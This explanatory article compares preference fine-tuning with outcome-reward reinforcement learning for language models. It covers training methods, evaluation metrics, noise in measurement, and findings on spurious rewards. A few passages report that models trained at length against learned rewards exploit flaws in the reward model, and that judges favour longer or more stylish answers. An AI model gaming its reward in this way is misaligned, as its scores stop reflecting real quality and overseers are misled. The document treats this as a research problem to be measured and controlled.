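# Preference Fine-Tuning, Outcome-Reward Reinforcement Learning and the Source of Capability Gains in Language Models

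## What are preference fine-tuning and outcome-reward reinforcement learning?

Preference fine-tuning and outcome-reward reinforcement learning are two methods for training a large language model further after it has learned to predict text. Preference fine-tuning uses judgments about which of several answers is best. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, the output receives a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Outcome-reward reinforcement learning bases the score on the final result, for example whether the number at the end of a math solution matches the answer key or whether a program passes its tests. OpenAI's use of preference fine-tuning in 2022 set the pattern for chatbots, and outcome rewards became a major stage of training in 2025. Many developers now apply both methods to the same model, and this is one reason people disagree about which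 one makes models more capable.

### The training pipeline

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. To produce an answer, the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, adjusts the model to predict the next token in text from the web, books and code. This text often amounts to 5 to 50 trillion tokens, according to Nathan Lambert's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026).

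Pretraining produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. Lambert gives an example with the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built from the same model, named Bush in a full sentence, added the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models gave the right name, and in this example the later training changed the form of the reply and where it ended.

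Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token, much as in pretraining. The model learns by imitation, without trying out its own answers or receiving grades. In preference fine-tuning and outcome-reward reinforcement learning, people or programs compare or score answers, usually ones the model wrote, and training makes the better ones more probable.

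Developers have rearranged these stages several times. In 2022, OpenAI started with SFT, then trained a model of human preferences, and then ran reinforcement learning against that model. The Tülu 3 recipe of November 2024 added outcome rewards at the end, after SFT and preference fine-tuning. Two months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek made outcome rewards central. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the company first ran reinforcement learning directly on a base model, producing the experimental model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For the released model, it used some SFT, then reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, then more SFT on filtered outputs, and finally reinforcement learning that combined rewards from checked answers with rewards based on preferences.

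Training recipes have since become less linear. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, describe a pattern that spread during 2026, in which a lab trains several specialist models, each with its own SFT and reinforcement learning, and then merges them into one by distillation. A single student model writes answers, and training moves its probabilities, token by token, toward those of the relevant specialist. DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each use more than ten specialists, while Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 skips this step. The boundary between pretraining and post-training has also become less clear. Developers now include worked reasoning in the last part of pretraining, and Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, considers it unclear whether a true base model, one with minimal ability to reason step by step, still exists. This makes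 it harder to credit an ability to one stage, because a model pretrained this way has already seen a good deal of reasoning before reinforcement learning starts.

### Training on preferences

Preferences are useful for tasks where nobody can write down what a correct answer is. For example, it would be hard to write a program that scores explanations of the moon landing for a six-year-old, but most people shown two explanations can quickly pick the better one.

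The classic method for training a model on such choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the version that others copied and used it to train OpenAI's InstructGPT models. They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps.

1. The contractors wrote model answers, and the team used these to fine-tune the pretrained model GPT-3. This SFT dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
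2. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, for some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. On these pairs the team trained a reward model, which is a language model altered so that it reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number.
3. The fine-tuned model wrote answers to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the language model to score higher.

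The third step uses the reward model's scores instead of human labels, so the quality of the procedure depends on how well the reward model predicts the contractors' choices.

To get from pairwise choices to a number, the reward model relies on a standard statistical account of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r and that only the gap between two scores matters:

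probability that a labeler prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When the two scores are equal, the formula gives a 50% probability that the labeler prefers A. That probability rises to 73% if A scores one point higher, 88% if it scores two points higher, and 95% if it scores three points higher. Training minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the answer the labeler chose. If the reward model scored the chosen answer one point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31. If it scored the chosen answer one point lower, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is larger. A formula that outputs probabilities suits the data because people disagree. The contractors who labeled the training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

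Only the differences between scores matter, so adding five points to every score would change nothing. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and no score means "correct". The InstructGPT team shifted the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

The reinforcement learning step then maximizes this quantity:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y an answer, π the policy (the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over answers) and π₀ the SFT model from which it started. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the SFT model. It is the average, over answers the policy writes, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer is under the policy than under the SFT model. An answer that has become ten times as probable contributes 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten, and β converts this into reward points.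 With β at 0.1, that answer needs an extra 0.23 points of reward to offset the penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained only on answers like those the SFT model writes. Its scores become unreliable as the policy's answers move away from these, so training can raise the score while the answers get worse, which is called over-optimization.

PPO adjusts the policy by computing an advantage for the tokens in each answer, which is how much better the reward was than another network, called the value model, predicted. It makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. PPO also clips these changes to limit how far one batch of answers can move the policy.

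*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a language model can be trained directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. Rearranging that solution expresses an answer's reward in terms of the ratio of its trained to its starting probability, plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) substitutes this expression for the reward in the Bradley–Terry loss, where the shared term cancels because the loss depends only on the difference between two answers' rewards.

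DPO takes much less compute than PPO. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on the same prompts, and PPO took about 28 hours on two machines while DPO took about 4 hours on one. PPO's average scores were slightly lower, but the team had not tuned the reward model and thought that more compute or tuning might well have raised them.

The preferences can also come from a model. For the helpfulness part of its reward, DeepSeek had another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, judge each pair of answers four times with the order shuffled, and kept the 66,000 pairs that had a clear enough winner.

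### Training on checked results

Outcome-reward reinforcement learning replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program or procedure that decides whether an answer is correct. *DeepSeek-R1* describes two common kinds. For math problems, the model has to put its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule can find it and compare it with the known solution. For competition programming, the verifier runs the model's code against a suite of test cases. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses the simplest form of reward, which is 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

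The method's usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), comes from Lambert and colleagues, whose definition differs little from that of RLHF. They kept the objective with its KL penalty but replaced the reward model with a function that gives 10 points for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. Half of their roughly 30,000 training prompts were math problems, a smaller share than the method's later reputation suggests. The rest were ordinary instructions with a constraint that a program could check.

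This kind of verifier checks only the final answer, so a failed solution gets no credit for its good steps, and a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound solution. DeepSeek deliberately left the reasoning unconstrained, hypothesizing that human-defined reasoning patterns might keep the model from finding better ones.

Something still has to turn these zeros and ones into changes in the model. PPO can do it, and Lambert and colleagues used PPO. The algorithm most associated with the method, however, is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). PPO's value model is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes up a lot of memory and computation, and it is awkward to train when the only reward arrives at the last token. GRPO drops it. Instead, the policy makes several attempts at the same question, called rollouts, and the group's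 average reward serves as the expectation:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. The rest of the algorithm resembles PPO, with a clipped update and a KL penalty that keeps the policy near a reference model.

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the two correct attempts more probable and those of the six wrong ones less probable. A correct attempt gets a larger advantage when successes are rarer. If only one attempt had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65. If seven had been correct, each would have received only +0.38, and the one wrong attempt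 would have received −2.65.

If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. *DAPO* (2025), which presents an open training system, reports that the number of problems with all-correct groups kept growing during training, so each batch held fewer useful problems. The system discards problems whose groups are all correct or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups. With this change, training reached the same performance sooner.

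A model learns nothing from a group of rollouts that are all wrong. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, it has about an 8% chance of at least one success in eight rollouts. The chance rises to 15% with 16 rollouts, the number used in DeepSeek-R1's training, and to 47% with 64, the number used in DeepSeekMath's. Larger groups therefore let the model learn from harder problems, but they require proportionally more computing. If the model never solves a problem, it can't learn from it at any group size.

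### The claim about thin and long stages

By the end of 2025, many people in the field had a settled view of how the two methods compare. Andrej Karpathy (2025), an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, published the best-known version on December 19 in *2025 LLM Year in Review*. He wrote that SFT and RLHF are both "relatively thin/short stages (minor finetunes computationally)", whereas RLVR trains against "objective (non-gameable) reward functions which allows for a lot longer optimization". According to Karpathy, RLVR returned so much capability per dollar that it took up computing power originally meant for pretraining, and most of the year's progress came from labs exploiting this new stage. Simon Willison (2025) quoted part of the passage in *2025*, a widely read annual review of language models, as a favorite explanation of why reasoning models mattered.

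The claim compares two methods that differ in several ways at once. Labs ran RLHF with a learned reward, PPO or DPO, and a modest compute budget, whereas in 2025 they ran RLVR with a checked reward, often GRPO, and a large and growing budget. If models trained with RLVR are better at math and code, the cause could be the source of the reward, the algorithm, or the amount of compute, and we can't separate these by comparing the two methods as labs used them.

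Karpathy's argument depends on the reward being "non-gameable". An answer key is harder to game than a network trained on rankings for 33,000 prompts, but the difference is one of degree. Lambert and colleagues also saw over-optimization with verifiers. When they loosened the KL penalty and let the model drift further from its starting point, its average score across their wider set of tests usually fell.

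The algorithm is the easiest of the three to separate out, because developers can use any of the main algorithms with either kind of reward and have already tried the combinations.

| Algorithm | Reward from preferences | Reward from a check on the result |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ouyang and colleagues, for InstructGPT | Lambert and colleagues, final stage of Tülu 3 |
| DPO | Rafailov and colleagues | *DeepSeekMath*, with pairs sorted by correctness |
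| GRPO | *DeepSeek-R1*, for general requests | *DeepSeek-R1*, for math, code and logic |

*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO with a learned reward model rather than a verifier. The reward model was itself trained on judgments of whether answers were correct, and the paper argues that scoring answers relative to their group suits reward models well because they learn from comparisons. People sometimes use "GRPO" and "RLVR" interchangeably, and then treat results for one as results for the other.

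The remaining factor is the amount of compute, which is partly the developers' choice. Training against verifiers has not always run longer. In their PPO experiments, Lambert and colleagues allotted 300,000 sampled answers to training against a reward model and 100,000 to training against verifiers. Training against verifiers has since grown so much that, Lambert estimates, reinforcement learning overall used more compute than pretraining by December 2026. Karpathy argues that the type of reward makes this much training possible, and DeepSeek's final training stage offers some direct support. That stage ran for 1,700 steps with one algorithm, GRPO. DeepSeek used rule-based rewards throughout but added preference rewards only for the last 400 steps, because it had found that longer training on them could lead the model to exploit flaws in the reward model.

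## What counts as a capability gain, and how is it measured?

Karpathy's claim is about capability per dollar, so testing it requires a measure of capability. Researchers use "gain" for three results: people like the model's answers more, the model is right more often on one try, or the model solves problems it could not solve before. Training can improve one of these and leave the others unchanged or worse. Papers on preference fine-tuning tend to report how highly people or judge models rate the answers, while papers on outcome rewards tend to report accuracy, so their results often can't be compared.

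### Win rate, pass@1 and pass@k

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which judges prefer a model's answer to the answer of a fixed baseline model. An Elo rating, a system borrowed from chess, puts many models on one scale:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rating of A − rating of B)/400))

Elo ratings use the Bradley–Terry model in different units. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 points means winning 91%. The best-known ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. Like a reward model's scores, these ratings have no natural zero. They measure how a model fares against other models, not whether its answers are correct.

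For problems with checkable answers, the usual measure is pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is correct, averaged over the problems in a test. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used pass@k to test Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, on 164 problems. One version solved 37.7% of them with a single try and 77.5% within a hundred tries. The second figure requires a way to pick a working program out of the hundred, and here the problem's own tests did that. When the team instead picked the program to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, the figure was 44.5%. Pass@1 is therefore closer to what an ordinary user gets, while pass@k at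 large k is closer to the share of problems the model can solve at all.

In practice nobody knows p, so researchers draw n samples for each problem, count the c correct ones and estimate:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the chance that k of the samples, picked at random, are all wrong. Suppose a model makes four attempts and one is correct. Three of the six pairs include the correct attempt, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5. With the observed success rate of 25%, the simpler formula would give 0.44. It is too low on average because it allows the same wrong attempt to be drawn twice. Chen, Tworek and colleagues took 200 samples per problem for values of k up to 100. The estimate is valid only if the samples are independent attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticizes evaluations that count the tests run on a single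 program instead of the number of attempts.

Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. For example, a base model might solve each of two problems 2% of the time and, after training, solve problem A 90% of the time and problem B never. Average pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%, while average pass@k at large k falls from nearly 100% to about 50%.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Mean pass@1 | Mean pass@100 |
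|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 2% | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Training raised mean pass@1 more than twentyfold, but the trained model can't solve any problem that was impossible for the base model. The trained model is far better for someone who needs one answer, but the base model does better from 35 tries onward, which makes it more useful to someone who can check a hundred answers. Researchers dispute how often real base models overtake their trained versions like this.

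### Length and style in preference scores

Judges tend to prefer longer answers, so a developer can raise a model's win rate by making its answers longer. AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which a language model judges the answers, had this weakness, and *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, a logistic regression predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. Setting that difference to zero gives an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. The correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98.

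Developers can still influence the length-controlled win rate. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) varied one model's rate between 23% and 29% by changing only the length limits in its instructions.

Human voters respond to style too. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, which ran Chatbot Arena, asked why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. To separate the effect of style from the rest of a model's strength, the group added length and markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, to the statistical model behind the ratings, and the ranking changed. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone. Arena, as the leaderboard's operator is now called, cautions that the analysis is observational. If cheerful answers are also better, correcting for cheerfulness removes some real quality.

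These corrections also don't show whether the winning answers are true. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave human and model judges answers with deliberate flaws, and the judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. *Style Outweighs Substance* compared the preferences of judge models with more concrete measures and found no correlation. A higher win rate is therefore weak evidence that more of the answers are correct.

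### Noise in accuracy scores

Checking final answers keeps a judge's preferences from affecting the score, but many of the tests are small. Research on reasoning relies heavily on AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which has 30 problems a year across its two papers, so each problem counts for 3.3 percentage points. If a model has a 30% chance on every problem, its score on a single run has a standard deviation of about 8 points from luck alone. Averaging ten runs reduces this to below 3 points.

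In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made in sampling. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points in pass@1 and recommend at least ten runs on tests this small. Running the same model on different computer clusters changed its AIME score by as much as 8 points.

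They then retested published models under uniform conditions, using repeated runs, which can distinguish a real gain from a lucky one. The three Open-RS models came from reinforcement learning on a small model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and their developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. In the retest they scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024. The starting model scored 28.7%, so the differences were well within the noise. DeepScaleR, trained from the same starting model, reached 37.0% and also improved on most of the other tests.

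Pass@k is noisy as well. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2026 with three seeds and eight answers per problem. Average accuracy stayed between 33.3% and 35.8%, but pass@8 was 53.3%, 56.7% and 66.7%, a difference of four problems between the lowest and highest.

Training adds its own randomness, which can't be measured by repeatedly testing one finished model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three training runs that differed only in their seed. The resulting models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any data or recipe change the project tested.

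Luck and sampling settings matter more at large k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses would include the correct answer 63% of the time. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer to one AIME 2025 problem through faulty reasoning. A stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an answer only if the reasoning is also sound. The best temperature, which controls how varied the samples are, also depends on k. For one Codex model it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, so testing at a single temperature can favor one measure over the other.

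Failing at large k doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, either. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 tries has a pass@100 of about 1%. In practice, saying that a model could not solve a problem before training means that it did not solve it within a certain number of tries.

### Starting scores that are too low

A gain is the difbetween a model's scores before and after training, so it looks too large if the starting score is too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models and found that most had significantly underreported the starting model's accuracy. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when measured correctly. Better prompts, recommended sampling settings or more reliable answer extraction could have produced the same improvement without training.

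Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba math model used in many of these studies, is especially sensitive to how it is prompted. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes an irrelevant prompt that raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, by 19.4 points over the default prompt. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the markup that presents a question as a turn in a conversation, made the model perform much worse before reinforcement learning. Much of the apparent gain from that training came from adapting to the template.

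### Gains from random and wrong rewards

The best-known warning about measuring gains comes from Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO several times, changing only the reward rule. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| Reward | Answers that earned a point | Change on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Those matching the answer key | +29.1 |
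| Majority vote | Those matching the starting model's most common answer in 64 tries | +27.1 |
| Wrong answer | Those matching a particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Random | About half, chosen by chance | +21.4 |
| Format | Any with an answer in a box | +13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, yet they gave Qwen almost three quarters of the gain it got from rewards for correct answers. They did little for Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse. OLMo models improved significantly only when rewarded for correct answers. The advantage of rewarding correct answers was also clearer on AIME 2025, whose problems were newer than the models' training data. The other rewards changed Qwen's score there by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

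Part of the 21.4-point gain may come from a low starting score. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same untrained model at 64.3% on MATH-500. Random rewards added about 6 points relative to that score, and correct rewards added about 14. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different settings, but it suggests that both gains were much smaller than they first appeared.

It is still odd that random rewards helped at all, because GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so random advantages should cancel out over time. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's clipping, which limits how much one round of updates can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token at 50% can rise to at most 60%. For a token at 85%, the limit is 102%, so clipping doesn't limit its increase. Random updates would then favor whatever the model already tends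 to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tended to write Python code in its solutions, although it couldn't run the code, and its solutions with code were more often right. Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions with code from 65% to over 90%. Forcing the model to begin with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training.

Wu and colleagues offer another explanation, that the pretraining data contained the test problems (contamination). When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. It also answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced the rest in only 3.8% of cases, and Qwen did so in none on LiveMathBench, a newer test. They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved performance on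 these problems, random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly destroyed performance.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside Qwen after training on spurious rewards. On MATH-500, the trained model assigned higher probability to the answers than before but was worse at predicting the text as a whole. They traced the recall to layers 18 to 20 and could strengthen or weaken it by scaling particular neurons there. Llama and OLMo did not show this pattern.

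But contamination doesn't seem to be the full explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that random rewards often helped Qwen even with clipping switched off, which counts against the explanation that clipping causes the gains. Random rewards also raised a distilled Llama model's score on MATH-500 from 65.6% to 76.6% before training collapsed. This is weak evidence against contamination, because the team reports that both the model's base and its teacher showed signs of having seen the test.

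Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, using newly generated arithmetic word problems. They trained OLMo 2 from checkpoints, which are copies saved at different points in its original training. From the checkpoint at the end of the main pretraining stage, correct rewards added 79.5 points on average and random rewards added 4.3. From a slightly later checkpoint, after further training on carefully selected text, random rewards added 26.8 points on average, though four of the eight runs produced most of that gain. The effect also varied across the twelve checkpoints tested from this later stage. The average change from random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints. Random rewards can therefore bring out abilities on problems the model has never seen, though unreliably.

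*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, considers the explanation for the random-reward gains still open. But every proposed explanation attributes them to what the model learned before reinforcement learning. In the original experiment, 7.7 of the 29.1 points gained depended on the reward being correct.

### Controls for a sound comparison

A fair comparison of preference fine-tuning and outcome-reward reinforcement learning has to start both from the same model, because two models with equal scores can gain very different amounts from the same training. Mao and colleagues gave the same training with correct rewards to two OLMo 2 checkpoints that both scored 3.5%. One checkpoint reached 8.5% in its best run, and the other reached 55%.

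Researchers should test both trained models and the starting model on the same problems and prompts, but a single fixed format may not be fair to all three. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models did best with their chat templates, while the Qwen base models did better without one. Researchers can instead test every model in several formats and measure gains from the starting model's best result.

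Training compute also has to match, including the compute used to sample rollouts and run a reward model. In the Tülu 3 comparison, PPO used about 14 times as many machine-hours as DPO, so a higher score for PPO would not have shown that it was the better algorithm at equal compute. At test time, the models need the same number of attempts and a length limit that lets them finish their answers, since a tight limit lowers the scores of models that reason at length.

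Finally, the comparison should cover several model families and include problems written after the models' training data was collected. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* also recommends a control run with spurious rewards. If random rewards raise a model's score nearly as much as correct ones, most of the improvement would have happened without the verifier.

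## What does preference fine-tuning change in a model?

Preference fine-tuning strongly affects whether a model does what the prompt asks, what it refuses, and how long and polite its answers are. It affects accuracy less, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it. Most of the controlled comparisons date from 2022 to 2024 and used models far weaker than today's, so they are a better guide to the direction of these effects than to their size in current models.

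### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues found in 2022 that OpenAI's labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, labelers chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. They still chose it 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. Labelers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. For the largest InstructGPT model, SFT and reinforcement learning together took less than 2% of the compute OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3.

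However, the small model encoded less knowledge than the large one. The table gives scores from the same paper on four standard benchmarks, with a few worked examples in each prompt. BLEU, the metric for French translation, measures overlap with a reference translation.

| Benchmark | GPT-3, 175B | After SFT, 175B | After PPO, 175B | InstructGPT, 175B | InstructGPT, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
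| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 | 58.3 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 23.9 |
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | 55.9 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 | 27.7 |

The 1.3B model that labelers preferred to GPT-3 scored 11 to 23 points below it on every one of these tests.

The "After PPO" column shows what Ouyang and colleagues called an alignment tax, a loss of performance on other tasks caused by training on preferences. They countered it by mixing ordinary next-token prediction on pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, and the models the paper calls InstructGPT include this step. It recovered most of the losses without making labelers like the answers less. A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. In tests on the 1.3B model, even a penalty 100 times the default failed to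 restore the scores, and it reduced the reward. SFT also caused some of the loss. Without examples in the prompt, the 175B model's DROP score fell from 27.5 to 15.8 after SFT alone, and InstructGPT scored 15.2.

The main gain was in following instructions. When the team asked in French for a short story about a time-traveling frog, GPT-3 produced more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story. The team chose this example by hand, but its toxicity tests also show that training made the model more responsive to instructions. The 175B models continued a set of text openings, and software rated the toxicity of the results from 0 to 1. With no instruction, InstructGPT and GPT-3 scored almost the same, at 0.234 and 0.231. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful (0.196 against 0.233) and much more toxic when instructed to be biased (0.400 against 0.285).

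Some gains from preference fine-tuning seem to go beyond style. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarizing, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The 1.3B version was an exception and did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size.

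### Benchmark scores in larger models

The alignment tax depended on model size. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained a range of Anthropic models on crowdworkers' choices between two replies. In some conversations the workers picked the more helpful reply, and in others they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply, which was treated as the worse one in training. The team averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and text completion. The small models got worse after RLHF, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no examples and stayed level when it included some. This would be expected if the training mainly taught the models to understand what a question was asking for, since examples in the prompt already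 supply that information. The team also noted that its 52B models had helped generate the preference data, so the data may have suited large models better.

The same team applied RLHF to models already fine-tuned on Python code. The preference data contained almost no programming, yet the larger models solved more HumanEval programming problems after RLHF. The 52B model improved at every number of attempts per problem from 1 to 100, even with the best sampling settings chosen separately for the models before and after RLHF. But the gains were modest, and prompting the original code model with a couple of code examples worked slightly better than RLHF.

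RLHF barely changed GPT-4's exam scores. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice questions from a range of academic and professional exams, and the RLHF model averaged 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the model's ability on exams came mainly from pretraining. Multiple-choice questions leave little room for misunderstanding the task, so this test would not measure most of what RLHF improves. On TruthfulQA, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and RLHF improved its score greatly, though OpenAI had not checked whether the later training data contained TruthfulQA questions.

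Post-training, the stages that follow pretraining, also made GPT-4's probabilities less reliable. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, answers it gives an 80% probability should be right about 80% of the time. The base model was highly calibrated on a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, but the post-trained model was much less so.

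### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The GPT-4 exam scores fitted what *LIMA* (2023) called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which of the formats it has seen to use when responding to users. If so, a small number of good examples should be enough for the later training. Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and answers, 750 from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and 250 written by hand, without any preference training.

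Crowdworkers then compared the result, LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, and in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4. This shows that a strong base model needs little fine-tuning data to produce answers people like. The comparison is weaker evidence about what RLHF adds, because LIMA and DaVinci003 had different base models and the test measured only which answers people preferred.

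Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained with SFT and RLHF, with its base model token by token. They had the chat model answer 1,000 questions, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far and checked how it ranked the chat model's token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The exceptions were mostly words that set the style or signaled caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", while words carrying facts rarely changed. The differences were largest at the start of an answer and shrank as it went on. Two models trained with SFT alone showed similar shifts, so the pattern isn't specific to preference training.

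They also replaced the training with a fixed prompt containing three example answers in the style of a helpful assistant. With this prompt, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B matched or beat their officially fine-tuned versions on a test of qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and factuality.

But these token counts can make the change look smaller than it is. In a 200-token answer, 7.8% is about 16 tokens outside the base model's top three, and one of them can determine the rest of the answer. For example, an answer that begins with "sorry" is likely to be a refusal. The method also gives the base model the chat model's preceding text at every step, and the base model might not have produced that text on its own.

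A later study, *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, tested whether base models could produce whole answers like those of aligned models, which are fine-tuned to act as assistants. Given example answers and rough hints about the content, the base models produced answers that resembled the aligned models' answers as closely as those resembled one another. However, the hints help substantially, and an answer can resemble an assistant's without being correct.

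The evidence on accuracy is a problem for the hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 training problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They then tested both copies on GSM8K's test problems.

| Training examples | Correct on GSM8K | Comparisons won, with GPT-4o as judge |
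|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from LIMA | 14.7% | 84.4% |
| 1,000 from GSM8K | 46.5% | 0.24% |

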